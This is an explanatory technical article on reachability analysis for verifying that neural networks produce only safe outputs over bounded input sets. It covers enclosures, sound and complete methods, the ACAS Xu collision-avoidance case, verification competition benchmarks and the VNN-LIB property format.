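# Reachability analysis of neural networks: checking that a bounded set of inputs yields only safe outputs

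## What the check asks

Reachability analysis of neural networks is a family of methods for proving that a trained network cannot produce a bad output from any input in a given range. An engineer chooses a bounded set of inputs, the input set X, and a set of acceptable outputs, the safe set S. The analysis then computes either the exact set of outputs the network can produce from X or a set guaranteed to contain them all. If the computed set lies inside S, the engineer has a proof for every input in X, including those never tested. These methods belong to formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs and hardware mathematically instead of sampling their behaviour. They matter most where a network controls a machine or classifies what its sensors detect, because a single wrong output in a rare situation can outweigh good average accuracy.

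### The network as a function

A feedforward network passes numbers through a fixed sequence of layers, with no loops. Each layer forms weighted sums of the numbers it receives and adds a constant to each sum, a step that mathematicians call an affine map. It then applies a fixed nonlinear function, the activation function, to the results. In the notation of Liu, Strong and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, layer i computes

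zᵢ = σᵢ(Wᵢ zᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ)

where zᵢ₋₁ holds the numbers from the previous layer, Wᵢ is a matrix of weights, bᵢ is a vector of constants called biases, and σᵢ is the activation function. The input x is z₀, the last layer gives the output y, and the network f is all the layers applied one after another. Training sets the weights and biases. By the time the check begins they are constants, and f is an ordinary function that anyone can evaluate.

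The most common activation in this literature is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), defined by ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Each neuron, or component of a layer, passes its sum on unchanged when the sum is positive and outputs 0 otherwise. If no neuron switched between these two cases anywhere in X, a ReLU network would be a single affine map on X and the check would be easy. But neurons do switch as the input varies, so the network is made up of affine pieces, and the number of pieces can grow very quickly with the number of neurons.

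A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons is enough to show most of what follows:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

y = h₁ + h₂

Both x₁ and x₂ range over [−1, 1], so the input set is a square. The safe set is y ≤ 2.5. The input (0.5, 0.2) gives h₁ = 0.7, h₂ = 0.3 and y = 1, while (−1, 0) gives y = 0. Over the whole square, the output range is exactly [0, 2], so the network is safe, and its largest output is 0.5 below the limit.

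### One question in three forms

The property to prove is that f(x) lies in S for every x in X. The reachable set, f(X) = {f(x) : x ∈ X}, contains all the outputs that X can produce. The network is safe exactly when f(X) ⊆ S, or equivalently, when the reachable set does not intersect the unsafe set, which is everything outside S. This is the same as saying that X contains no counterexample, meaning an input x for which f(x) is outside S.

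These formulations are logically equivalent, but they suggest different methods. For the first two, the natural method is to propagate the set X through the layers and check where the outputs land. For the third, it is to search X for an input with an unsafe output and, if the search finds none, to show that none exists.

The search alone, without the argument, is testing. Running the network on many points of X settles the matter at once if a bad output turns up. A long run of good outputs settles nothing, since X contains infinitely many points and any finite sample leaves gaps. Quite a lot fits into a gap. Give the small network three more hidden neurons that together add this term to y:

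3,000,000 × [ReLU(x₁ − 0.5) − 2 ReLU(x₁ − 0.500001) + ReLU(x₁ − 0.500002)]

The term is zero almost everywhere. On a strip two millionths wide it rises to 3 and falls back, and where it peaks, the output is at least 4, far outside the safe set. The strip covers one millionth of the square. A test of 5,000 random points will miss it more than 99% of the time, and a test of 1.5 million will still miss it more than 20% of the time. Output weights in the millions would look odd in such a small network, but in a deep network, products of ordinary weights can create similarly steep slopes.

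A better search helps to find counterexamples, but it does not help when there are none. Attack algorithms follow the network's gradient towards inputs that it gets wrong, and they are often fast. But a failed attack does not prove that no such input exists, as Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2018) point out in *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*.

### Safe, unsafe, unknown

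Knowing the exact reachable set f(X) is enough to reliably tell safe cases from unsafe ones. *Reachable Set Computation and Safety Verification for Neural Networks with ReLU Activations* (Xiang, Tran and Johnson, 2017) gives a way to compute this set for ReLU networks. The computation required rises steeply with the size of the network, so many methods instead compute an enclosure, a set E that is certain to contain f(X) but may be larger.

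If an enclosure E of the output set f(X) lies inside the safe set S, then every output is safe, because f(X) ⊆ E and E ⊆ S imply f(X) ⊆ S. E may also contain points that the network never outputs for inputs in X, but these don't affect the proof because they are safe too.

An enclosure that extends outside the safe set doesn't show whether the network is safe. Suppose the safe set is y ≤ 2.5 and a method encloses the output of the small network (without the spike) in [0, 4]. The network is safe because no input produces an output above 2, but the method can't show this because its enclosure extends past 2.5. If the safe set is y ≤ 1.5 instead, the enclosure is the same but the network is unsafe, since the input (1, 0) gives y = 2. The enclosure alone can't distinguish these cases, so the method should report "unknown" in both.

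Proving a violation requires a concrete counterexample, an input from X whose output falls outside S. A point of the enclosure outside S is not enough, because the network may never produce it. For example, the value 3 lies in [0, 4] and outside the safe set, but no input leads to it. Anyone with a copy of the network can check a counterexample with a single evaluation. A "safe" verdict has no such quick check, so anyone relying on it must trust that the method reasoned correctly about infinitely many inputs.

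Some software labels its answers differently. In the conventions of Liu and colleagues, a solver may return "violated" just because its enclosure of the possible outputs extends outside the safe set, though they note that the property may still hold. A "violated" answer given without an example of an unsafe input therefore means "unknown".

*Output Reachable Set Estimation and Verification for Multi-Layer Neural Networks* (Xiang, Tran and Johnson, 2017) gives a procedure that returns "safe", "unsafe" or "uncertain". It covers the input set X with a grid of small cells and runs the network at the centre of each. If any centre in X gives an unsafe output, the procedure returns "unsafe" and stops. Otherwise it bounds how far the output can move within each cell and joins the resulting boxes into a set that encloses all possible outputs for X. It returns "safe" if this enclosure does not overlap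 the unsafe set and "uncertain" if it does.

Xiang and colleagues tested the method on a network that predicts the position of the tip of a two-jointed robot arm from its joint angles. The training data came only from the arm's normal working zone, with both angles between 75 and 105 degrees. The safety requirement was that the predicted position stay inside a rectangle for all angles between 60 and 120 degrees, a range that included a buffer zone where the network had seen no data. The first enclosure extended outside the rectangle, so the result was "uncertain". They then ran 5,000 random simulations and found no unsafe outputs, but did not treat that as proof. Shrinking the cells from a radius of 0.05 to 0.02 tightened the enclosure enough to fit inside the rectangle, which proved the same network safe.

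### Sound and complete

A method is sound if it never returns "safe" when a counterexample exists. It is complete if, given enough time, it always returns "safe" or "unsafe" and never "unknown". Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that prints "unknown" for every network is sound. Dropping soundness is still worse than dropping completeness, because an unsound method can certify a dangerous network, while an incomplete one only wastes some effort. Every method in the survey by Liu and colleagues is mathematically sound, and many give up completeness for speed. The survey also requires a complete method's "unsafe" verdicts to be true. Otherwise, a program could count as complete by guessing "unsafe" whenever it got stuck.

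For ReLU networks, complete methods exist at least in principle. The lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) give a proof. It represents each neuron with weighted sum z and output v by the formula "either z ≤ 0 and v = 0, or z > 0 and v = z". Joining these formulas layer by layer expresses the whole network in linear real arithmetic, a logic whose formulas combine sums and comparisons of real numbers with "for all" and "there exists". Algorithms can decide the truth of any such statement if the weights are rational numbers, as stored weights are, so a computer can answer any question about a ReLU network that can be written in this logic.

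The check may take a very long time. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for it. The naive approach treats the two cases of each neuron separately and faces up to 2ⁿ combinations for n neurons, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 neurons. Practical solvers avoid nearly all of these combinations on many problems, but no one can guarantee in advance that they will do so on a new one.

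### Where the word comes from

The idea of reachability is older than the verification of neural networks. In a dynamical system, one whose state changes over time by fixed rules, a state is reachable if some permitted starting state leads to it. Computer scientists use reachability to look for bugs, such as two programs holding a shared resource at the same time, and control engineers use it to analyze physical motion. The study of hybrid systems combined these two uses, because such systems mix continuous change with discrete switching, as when a thermostat turns a heater on and off. *Reachability Analysis for Cyber-Physical Systems* dates the formal study of hybrid systems to the early 1990s.

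A single evaluation of a network has no states and no passage of time, so reachability had to be adapted. In *An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks*, Lomuscio and Maganti (2017) replaced the starting states with a set of input vectors I, and the states being checked with a set of output vectors O. O is reachable from I if the network f maps some x in I to a vector in O. If O is the set of unsafe outputs, the network is safe when O is not reachable from I.

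Their main example was a network that balances a pole on a moving cart. It receives the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular velocity, and it scores two actions, pushing left and pushing right. Lomuscio and Maganti wrote four rules, each giving a situation in which pushing right should score higher by a set margin, and used a solver to search for an input that broke each one. For three of the rules, no such input existed. The fourth rule covered a cart close to the left end of its track, and in under a second the solver found an input that broke it, with position −2.0, speed −0.4, angle −0.15 degrees and angular velocity 0.1. They reported that the controller pushes the wrong way there. This result is more useful than a bare "unsafe" because an engineer can run the network on those four numbers and see it fail.

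Other researchers were working on the same question at about the same time, sometimes under different names. Katz and colleagues had posted their method in February 2017, four months before Lomuscio and Maganti, and framed the task as finding values that satisfy a system of constraints. The two papers by Xiang, Tran and Johnson, from August and December of that year, introduced the terms "reachable set" and "enclosure", which control theorists already used for dynamical systems. In 2018 Ruan and colleagues computed numbers instead of sets, namely the smallest and largest values that a function of the network's outputs takes over the inputs, up to a chosen error. For the small network above, a suitable function is y − 2.5. Its largest value is −0.5, which is below zero by more than any reasonable error, so the network is safe. Their method needs a limit on how fast the outputs can change with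 the inputs, but it does not need ReLUs.

The check covers one evaluation of the network and does not account for time. When the network's output moves a machine, and the machine's new position becomes part of the network's next input, the check does not establish whether the sequence of evaluations is safe.

### ACAS Xu, the standard test case

Much of the work since 2017 has been tested on one family of networks, built for ACAS Xu. This is the version of the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X for unmanned aircraft, and it tells an aircraft how to turn when another one comes near. Its designers computed the best advice in advance and stored it as a table of scores. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) report in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* that the table has five scores for each of 120 million combinations of the seven variables that describe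 an encounter. Even after the designers had thinned the table by a factor of 180, it took up more than 2 gigabytes, too much for certified aircraft computers, so they trained neural networks to imitate it.

One large network was accurate but slow, so Julian and colleagues split the table into 45 parts, one for each combination of the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, and trained a small network on each part. In the prototype that Katz and colleagues analysed, each network has 300 ReLU neurons in six hidden layers. The five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. The five outputs are scores for the possible advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3. The system selects the advisory with the lowest score. Together,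 the 45 networks take up less than 3 megabytes.

Over 1.5 million simulated encounters, the single large network had 1.27 near mid-air collisions per 10,000, compared with 1.55 for the table it imitated. This is good evidence about typical encounters, but Julian and colleagues note that it cannot guarantee correct behaviour in every state. The case suits verification unusually well because the network has only five inputs, each with a physical meaning, and the table is an independent record of what the network should have advised.

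Katz and colleagues got all three kinds of answer when they checked these networks. Two of their properties require that the network never advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead, and Reluplex proved both on all 42 networks they tested. Another property requires one network to advise either "clear of conflict" or "weak left" when vertical separation is large and the last advisory was "weak left". Reluplex found a counterexample, an input for which the network's output differed from the table's. Simulations had already given signs of the discrepancy, and the remedy was to retrain the network. Reluplex timed out before determining whether another network ever advises a strong turn when vertical separation is large.

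Reluplex is complete, so in theory it never ends in "unknown". In practice it can time out, which also leaves the property undecided, and a timeout reflects the solver and the time allowed as much as the network. *Reachability Analysis for Feed-Forward Neural Networks using Face Lattices* (2020) reports that on one ACAS Xu network Reluplex exceeded the 18,000-second limit without an answer, while the paper's method proved the same property in 247 seconds.

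## Choosing the set of inputs

Every verification result for ACAS Xu holds only for the input set X that an engineer specified before the solver started. If X is too narrow, the proof doesn't cover some inputs that the network will receive in use. If X is too broad, the solver may time out or return a counterexample that could never occur in practice.

Researchers mostly use five kinds of set: small balls around data points, boxes of physical quantities, meaningful changes (such as a camera movement), boxes around sentences, and the whole space of possible states. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes benchmarks of all five kinds, on which 13 tools competed.

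### Balls around data points

The most common set starts from one input whose correct answer the engineer knows, and adds every input close to it:

B(x̂, ε) = {x : ‖x − x̂‖ ≤ ε}

Here x̂ is the data point, ε is the radius, and ‖·‖ is a norm, a way of measuring distance. Most benchmarks use the maximum norm, which is the largest change in any single coordinate. With this norm the ball is a cube, because each coordinate can move by up to ε independently of the others. Researchers usually try to prove local robustness, which means that every input in the ball gets the same class as x̂.

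In one 2026 benchmark, two small image classifiers label 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset. Each photograph is a list of 3,072 numbers, and ε is 1/255. Image files normally store each number as a whole step from 0 to 255, so this radius lets every number go up or down by one step, a change nobody would notice. The set can still hold 3³⁰⁷² images, even counting only those that a file can store. A ball can also keep most of the inputs fixed. In a benchmark on VGG-16, a classifier with 138 million parameters, the sets range from changes to a single pixel to changes to all 150,528 pixel values.

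A second photograph of the same cat, taken a moment later, will almost certainly differ from the first by more than one step in at least one pixel, and so lie outside the ball. If a network is proved safe on the balls around 10,000 test images, each proof covers only its own ball, and the images between the balls remain unchecked.

The usual summary figure is certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a tool proves the whole ball safe. Ladner and colleagues list a CIFAR-10 network with an ordinary accuracy of 83.54% and a certified accuracy of 66.04% at radius 2/255. This suggests that a tool could prove the ball safe for about two in three new photographs from the same source. That is a statistical estimate, and each new photograph still needs its own proof.

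### Boxes of physical quantities

When each input has a physical meaning, an engineer can simply set a range for each one:

X = {x : lᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ uᵢ for every i}

The Reluplex study used such boxes for ACAS Xu. For one of its two properties about an intruder directly ahead, the box is

1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, 3.10 ≤ ψ ≤ π, 980 ≤ v_own ≤ 1200, 960 ≤ v_int ≤ 1200

where ρ is the distance to the intruder in feet, θ is the direction in which it lies, ψ is its heading relative to the aircraft's own, and the last two are the speeds in feet per second. Angles are in radians, so the intruder is within about 3.4 degrees of dead ahead and flying almost straight at the aircraft.

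This set covers a whole type of encounter rather than being centred on a data point. A pilot could read it and object to it, for example because it leaves out some nearly head-on approaches. Headings wrap around, so a relative heading of −3.12 radians is also nearly head-on, from slightly the other side. It lies outside the box, so the proof does not cover it.

A box also lets its coordinates vary independently, but physical quantities often depend on one another. For example, one competition benchmark concerns networks that predict how to run a power grid from the demand at each point. Its proposers vary the demands within a range and acknowledge that the result does not exactly match physical laws.

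Units are another source of error. Most networks take scaled inputs, so an engineer must scale the box the same way. A scaling mistake produces a valid proof about the wrong inputs. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a drug-delivery system, avoids the problem by attaching the scaling step to the front of the network. The engineers then write the box in clinical units, and the software loads the scaling constants from a file.

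Some properties are of little use unless they hold everywhere, and for these the box is the whole state space, within bounds that someone still has to choose. The cersyve benchmark checks neural safety certificates. Such a certificate marks out a region of states that all respect the safety limits and that the controlled system never leaves once inside. The system could leave through a single bad state, so every state has to be checked. The 2026 competition had 12 of these problems, on systems with two to six state variables. The best tools proved six safe and found counterexamples to the rest.

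### Changes with a meaning

A camera that moves slightly changes every pixel at once, in a coordinated way. If g(t) is the image after a movement of size t, the natural input set is

X = {g(t) : −r ≤ t ≤ r}

Only one number varies during the movement, so the input set X is a curve through the space of images. Most tools expect a box instead. The MetaRoom benchmark, in which networks recognise indoor objects in images of 5,376 numbers, therefore uses the box bounded by each pixel's lowest and highest values during the movement.

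That box contains far more than the curve. Suppose two pixels lie on either side of a sharp edge, and one brightens as the other darkens when the camera moves. Their values are x₁ = t and x₂ = 1 − t, with t going from 0 to 1. Each pixel takes every value in [0, 1], so the box is a square. It includes (0, 0), where both pixels are dark, although no camera position produces that image.

Suppose the two pixels are the inputs to the small network from the previous section, y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and the output is safe if y is at least 0.5. For the images that the camera can produce, y = 1 + ReLU(2t − 1), which lies between 1 and 2, so the network is safe. A solver that checks the whole box finds the counterexample (0, 0), where y = 0. The camera can't produce that image, so the counterexample doesn't show that the network is unsafe for the camera. A proof that the network is safe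 on the whole box would have covered the camera's images too.

In MetaRoom the camera movements are tiny, for example a shift of a hundredth of a millimetre or a turn of 0.00025 degrees. The best tools proved 93 of the 100 problems safe and found counterexamples to six. A robot's camera shakes by much more than a hundredth of a millimetre, so the 93 proofs cover very little of what it would record. The six counterexamples may be combinations of pixels that no camera movement produces.

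### Putting a generator in front of the network

The two-pixel calculation also contains a way around this problem. It substituted the formula for the images into the network and let t vary, so the impossible images never came up. In general, let G be a map that turns a few parameters p into an input for the network, and let P be a box of parameters. The input set is X = {G(p) : p ∈ P}, and the outputs to check are

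f(X) = {f(G(p)) : p ∈ P}

The tool treats G and f as one longer network whose input set is the box P. This step is exact, however curved X is. G can be a renderer, which computes an image from a description of a scene, or a generative model, a network that has learned from examples to produce realistic data.

Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, used generative models to describe changes such as fog, blur and shear (a slanting of the image). Their input set for an image x is

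S(x) = {G(x, μ(x) + zσ(x)) : ‖z‖ ≤ δ}

The vector z controls the change. Two further networks, μ and σ, set the typical change for the image x and how far z can move the change away from it. The competition's shear benchmark applies this to handwritten digits. Its combined network takes 792 numbers, but the 784 that are pixels of the original digit stay fixed, so only eight vary. Several tools solved all 72 problems, finding 64 safe and eight unsafe.

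These guarantees depend on the generator. If it never learned to produce some kind of slanted 7, the proof doesn't cover that 7. Wu and colleagues cite a theorem that, when training goes well enough, there is very probably a generated image close to each real one, but the real image itself may still be outside the set. The size of the set is also hard to interpret, because δ is a distance among the generator's internal parameters, is scaled differently for each image, and doesn't correspond to a fixed angle of slant. One advantage is that each counterexample comes with an image, so an engineer can look at it and decide whether the classifier failed on a reasonable digit or the generator drew a bad one.

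The aircraft-taxiing benchmark comes from *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021). A camera on the wing of a small aircraft photographs the runway, and a network estimates from the picture how far the aircraft is from the centre line and how far its heading is off. Nobody can write down bounds on the picture's 128 pixels that mean "looks like a runway", so Katz, Corso and colleagues trained a generator on 10,000 simulated pictures. The generator takes the aircraft's position p and heading error θ, plus two latent variables, z₁ and z₂, for everything else that changes the view, such as whether a dash of the centre line is visible. The input set is then a four-dimensional box, with a range for each variable.

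Katz and colleagues had to simplify a good deal to get there. According to *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024), they shrank the original colour images from 200 by 360 pixels to 8 by 16 in grey and replaced the first generator with a smaller network that the tool could handle. After a first round of analysis, they also found that the generator often drew flawed images when z₁ or z₂ was near the end of its range, so they cut the range from ±1 to ±0.8. This was reasonable, but removing part of the set after seeing the results shows how much freedom there is in choosing it.

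They also measured how well the generator covers the training pictures by computing the distance from each one to the nearest picture the generator can produce. This showed that another generator had missed large parts of the centre-line dashes. The distances for the better generator were smaller but not zero, so the proofs do not strictly cover even the pictures it was trained on. They used training pictures from only one 200-metre stretch of one runway in a flight simulator, and left other weather and times of day to future work.

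### Boxes around sentences

Text is harder because sentences do not form a continuous space. A language system first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, called an embedding, using a model meant to place sentences of similar meaning close together. A small classifier can then take the embeddings as input, and a tool can check the classifier.

Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, start from a sentence s₀ and generate variants s₁, …, sₙ that should keep its meaning, using typing errors, changes to words, and paraphrases by a language model. They embed all of them and draw the smallest box that contains the results:

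H = {x : minⱼ E(sⱼ)ᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ maxⱼ E(sⱼ)ᵢ for every i}

where E is the embedding. They rotate the axes first, so that the box fits the points more tightly. A convex hull, the smallest convex shape around the points, would fit better still, but computing one in so many dimensions takes too long.

The competition's safeNLP benchmark has 1,080 such boxes in a 30-dimensional space. Some are for questions about whether the user is talking to a machine, and the others are for medical questions. The best tools decided every case, finding 418 safe and 662 unsafe.

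Users can't necessarily fool the classifier in 662 ways. Casadio and colleagues point out that usually only a tiny fraction of the points in a box correspond to valid sentences, a problem they call the embedding gap. The embedding has no inverse, so an engineer can confirm that the classifier mislabels a counterexample but can't turn it back into text to check whether a user could type it.

The safe boxes may also leave out paraphrases that nobody generated, so the proof does not cover them, and may include sentences with a different meaning. Casadio and colleagues asked the language model Vicuna to rephrase "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" and got "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which is no longer a question about being human. If that sentence lies in a verified box, the proof guarantees that the classifier mislabels it.

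### Why larger sets are harder

Enlarging the set can address these gaps, but it can also make the property itself false. If X lies inside a larger set X′, then X′ contains every counterexample in X and may contain more.

A larger input set also makes the computation harder. In the small network, a ball of radius 0.1 around (0.5, 0.2) keeps x₁ + x₂ between 0.5 and 0.9, and x₁ − x₂ between 0.1 and 0.5. Both are positive, so neither neuron switches and the network is just y = 2x₁, with outputs from 0.8 to 1.2. At radius 0.2, x₁ − x₂ can fall to −0.1, so the second neuron switches inside the set, and the solver has to treat two cases or use a looser enclosure.

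Splitting a large set into small ones helps, but the number of pieces can become enormous. The ball of radius 0.1 covers 1% of the square [−1, 1]², so 100 of them fill it. Filling the space of CIFAR-10 images with balls of radius 1/255 would take more than 10⁶⁴⁰⁰ balls.

In the shear experiments by Wu and colleagues, the number of digits proved safe fell sharply as δ increased. Their method proved 76 of 100 digits safe within 20 minutes each at δ = 0.1, four at δ = 0.2, and none at δ = 0.5. The unproved cases include timeouts, so these numbers don't measure how often the classifier fails. Some of the unproved digits probably can be misclassified when sheared, because the same style of training gave a classifier that was right on 97.9% of ordinary test digits but only 71.6% of sheared ones. Training that accounted for shear raised accuracy on sheared digits to 96.5%, and the share of digits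 proved safe at δ = 0.1 from 62.4% to 86.6%.

For text, Casadio and colleagues found a similar trade-off with balls around single sentences. Small balls were easy to verify but contained almost no other sentences, while larger ones contained more but often failed verification. Boxes built from variants of a sentence did better on both counts, partly because of their size and partly because of their shape.

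### An assumption the proof cannot check

A solver takes the input set X as given. If real inputs fall outside X, the "safe" verdict is still true but does not apply to them. If a mistake leaves X empty, every property becomes provable, because an empty set contains no counterexamples. Evidence that X matches real conditions must come from outside the solver, mainly from recorded sensor data and a written statement of where the system is allowed to operate.

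Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, used recorded data to choose the input set for an Audi network that reads camera images and outputs the next point a car should steer towards. When they let every pixel take any value, the solver always found counterexamples, such as images without texture, that experts rejected as unrealistic. So they defined the input set at a layer near the end of the network instead. They ran the training images through the network, recorded the lowest and highest value of each neuron in that layer, and used those ranges as the set. Ranges for single neurons were often too loose, so they sometimes also recorded the range of the difference between neighbouring neurons.

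They still needed a way to express "the road bends to the right", so they trained a second small network to recognise right-hand bends from the same neurons. With this they proved that the Audi network never outputs a suggestion to steer far left when the road bends right. They could not prove the same for going straight, and suspected that a flaw in the network was the reason. The proof assumes that future images keep the neurons within the recorded ranges. Those ranges came from one segment of a German motorway, and the car would have to check while driving that the neurons stay within them. The proof also assumes that the second network recognises right-hand bends. The proof does not cover any bend that the second network misses, so that network's error rate limits the guarantee.

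The other starting point is the operational design domain, the conditions in which a system is allowed to run. For automated driving, these may include the type of road and the weather. *VeriODD* (Rafie, Schindler and Rausch, 2025) presents a tool that translates a description of the domain from a readable text format into logical constraints. A solver can then check whether the description contradicts itself and whether the current conditions satisfy it. The constraints make the domain precise, but a constraint such as "light rain" doesn't define a set of images. To check a neural network that processes camera images, someone still has to map weather to pixels, for example with an image generator.

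Checking is much simpler when the domain is a finite list, because the network can be run on each input and no set has to be passed through it. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) does this for collision-avoidance networks that, like the ACAS Xu networks, imitate a table of correct advice. It defines the domain as the entries of the table and runs the network on every one. Wherever the network gives the wrong advice, a small extra table stores the right answer and overrides it, so the combined system is correct on the whole list. But aircraft also fly through states between the entries, so whether the guarantee holds in a real flight depends on the rule that matches each measured state to a table entry.

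## Writing down which outputs are safe

A network is safe on the input set X if every input in X produces an output in the safe set S. To define S, an engineer has to turn a requirement such as "warn the pilot" into a condition on the network's numerical outputs. The condition usually consists of linear inequalities, because most solvers can handle those.

### From a requirement to inequalities

When a network outputs a single number, the safe set is usually an interval. In one benchmark from the 2026 competition, one network generates an image of the view from a car with another vehicle at a requested distance, and a second network estimates that distance from the image. The requested distance varies over a small range, and the estimate must stay within a slightly wider range around the same centre.

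A classifier gives each class a score and picks the highest. If the right class is c, the output is safe when

y_c > y_j for every other class j

Each of these inequalities describes a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. The safe set is the region where all the half-spaces overlap. Such a flat-faced region is called a polytope (strictly, a polyhedron if it extends without limit). The competition's traffic-sign classifiers distinguish 43 classes, so each of their safe sets needs 42 half-spaces.

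The ACAS Xu networks pick the lowest score instead. Property 3, whose input box the previous section gave, requires the network to advise some turn when an intruder is almost dead ahead. The network breaks this rule when "clear of conflict" (COC) has the lowest score, so the unsafe set is

y_COC ≤ y_WL and y_COC ≤ y_WR and y_COC ≤ y_SL and y_COC ≤ y_SR

where W and S stand for weak and strong, and L and R for left and right. A tie counts as unsafe. The output is safe if at least one of the four turns has a lower score than COC. The unsafe set is therefore a single polytope, while the safe set is a union of four half-spaces.

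Property 8, the rule from the first section that permits either COC or "weak left", has a safe set that is a union of two polytopes:

(y_COC < y_WR and y_COC < y_SL and y_COC < y_SR) or (y_WL < y_WR and y_WL < y_SL and y_WL < y_SR)

If the condition in an "if-then" rule concerns the inputs, it goes into the input set X and leaves the safe set S simple. A condition on the outputs makes S a union. For example, "if y₁ is above 1, then y₂ must be below 0" becomes "y₁ ≤ 1 or y₂ < 0".

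Some unions have many pieces. An object detector in the competition proposes five boxes in each of 169 grid cells, and the output is safe if at least one of the 845 boxes identifies the right object with enough confidence.

### Testing whether the outputs fit

Suppose a tool has computed an enclosure E, and the safe set is the half-space c·y ≤ d, where c is a list of weights and c·y is the weighted sum of the outputs. The tool finds the largest value of c·y in E. If that value is at most d, all of E is safe.

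For a box this takes one pass over the outputs: use the upper limit of each output with a positive weight and the lower limit of each output with a negative one. For a polytope it is a linear programme, the problem of maximising a weighted sum under linear inequalities, which standard software solves quickly. Many tools store a polytope as a star set, in the form

y = v + Vα, with Pα ≤ q

where v is a fixed point, the columns of V are directions, and the coefficients α obey the linear inequalities on the right. The tool then maximises c·v + (c·V)α over α. If S is an intersection of 42 half-spaces, it solves 42 such programmes.

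As an example with two outputs, we can use the hidden values of the small network from the first section, h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂). As the inputs range over the square, the pairs (h₁, h₂) fill the triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2). The safety condition h₁ + h₂ ≤ 2.5 corresponds to c = (1, 1). A linear function reaches its maximum over a triangle at a corner, and h₁ + h₂ equals 0, 2 and 2 at the corners, so the network is safe. A cruder method might establish only that h₁ and h₂ each lie in [0, 2]. Over that box the maximum of h₁ + h₂ is 4, which exceeds 2.5, so the check is undecided, as it was in the first section.

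Unions need a different test. Suppose the rule is "h₁ ≤ 1.2 or h₂ ≤ 1.2". The triangle's corner (2, 0) violates the first condition and its corner (0, 2) violates the second, so a tool that checked the whole triangle against one condition at a time would fail to prove the rule. The rule still holds, because an output that broke it would have h₁ + h₂ above 2.4, and no point of the triangle has a sum above 2.

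That argument involves checking for an overlap with the unsafe set, which here is the single region where h₁ and h₂ both exceed 1.2. One linear programme can confirm that the triangle doesn't overlap this region. Property 3 can be checked the same way, since its unsafe set is also one polytope.

The unsafe set can have many pieces too. An output breaks a union rule only if it violates at least one inequality from every piece. Property 8 has two pieces with three inequalities each, which gives nine combinations. Three of these are enough to describe the unsafe set, which contains every output where "weak right", "strong left" or "strong right" scores no higher than either permitted advisory. Such shortcuts don't always exist. Twenty pieces of three inequalities each give about 3.5 billion combinations, so a solver has to avoid listing them all.

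### Describing the counterexample

Most tools read properties from a file in a shared format, VNN-LIB, which accompanies the file that holds the network. The file describes counterexamples instead of safe outputs. For property 3 it gives the limits on the five inputs, followed by

```
(assert (<= Y_0 Y_1))
(assert (<= Y_0 Y_2))
(assert (<= Y_0 Y_3))
(assert (<= Y_0 Y_4))
```

where Y_0 is the score for COC and the others are the scores for the four turns. The solver looks for an input that makes every line true. If it finds one, it answers "satisfiable", and the network is unsafe. If it proves that none exists, it answers "unsatisfiable", and the network is safe. For a classifier, the file joins the rival classes with "or", because any one of them winning is a failure.

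Writing down the unsafe outputs suits constraint solvers, which look for one assignment that meets all the conditions, but it's easy to get backwards. If an engineer writes down the safe outputs instead, the solver returns "unsatisfiable" for a network that breaks the rule on every input in the input set, and the network appears to be proved safe.

Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) point out in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that the original VNN-LIB format had no formal grammar, so different solvers accepted incompatible variants. It also assumed one network with one input and one output. In *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, Daggitt (2025) announced a replacement with a formal grammar and a mathematical definition of what each file means. A file can now declare several networks, each with several inputs and outputs, and put conditions on hidden layers.

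A property in version 2.0 can also multiply variables. If a network outputs a voltage and a current, an engineer can limit the power, which is their product. Ladner and colleagues list nonlinear operations as new in version 2.0, but Roy and colleagues write that version 1.0 had the same arithmetic. In practice, the operations an engineer could use under version 1.0 depended on each tool's parser. The linear programme above cannot handle products of variables, so the solver needs other methods for them.

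### Comparing two runs or two networks

Some requirements, such as monotonicity, concern a pair of outputs. A network is monotonic in an input if raising that input, with the others fixed, never lowers the output. The small network, y = h₁ + h₂, is monotonic in x₁ because neither h₁ nor h₂ falls as x₁ rises. It is not monotonic in x₂, because going from (0, −1) to (0, 0) lowers y from 1 to 0. The counterexample has to include both points, since neither output is wrong on its own.

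Two copies of the network turn this into an ordinary single-pass check. The combined network takes both inputs and returns both outputs:

F(x, x′) = (f(x), f(x′))

To check x₁, the input set contains the pairs with x₁ ≤ x′₁ and x₂ = x′₂, and the safe set is y ≤ y′. This doubles the number of inputs, and the solver has to track how the copies are related. If it bounds them separately, it finds only that y and y′ both lie in [0, 2], which doesn't show that y ≤ y′. In version 2.0, a specification can declare one network "equal to" another, so the solver can treat them as copies and reuse results from one for the other.

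Monotonicity around one known input is easier to write down, because the output there is a constant that can be computed in advance. An older benchmark from Collins Aerospace checks this local property in networks that estimate the remaining life of aircraft parts, for shifts of 5% to 20% from a recorded input.

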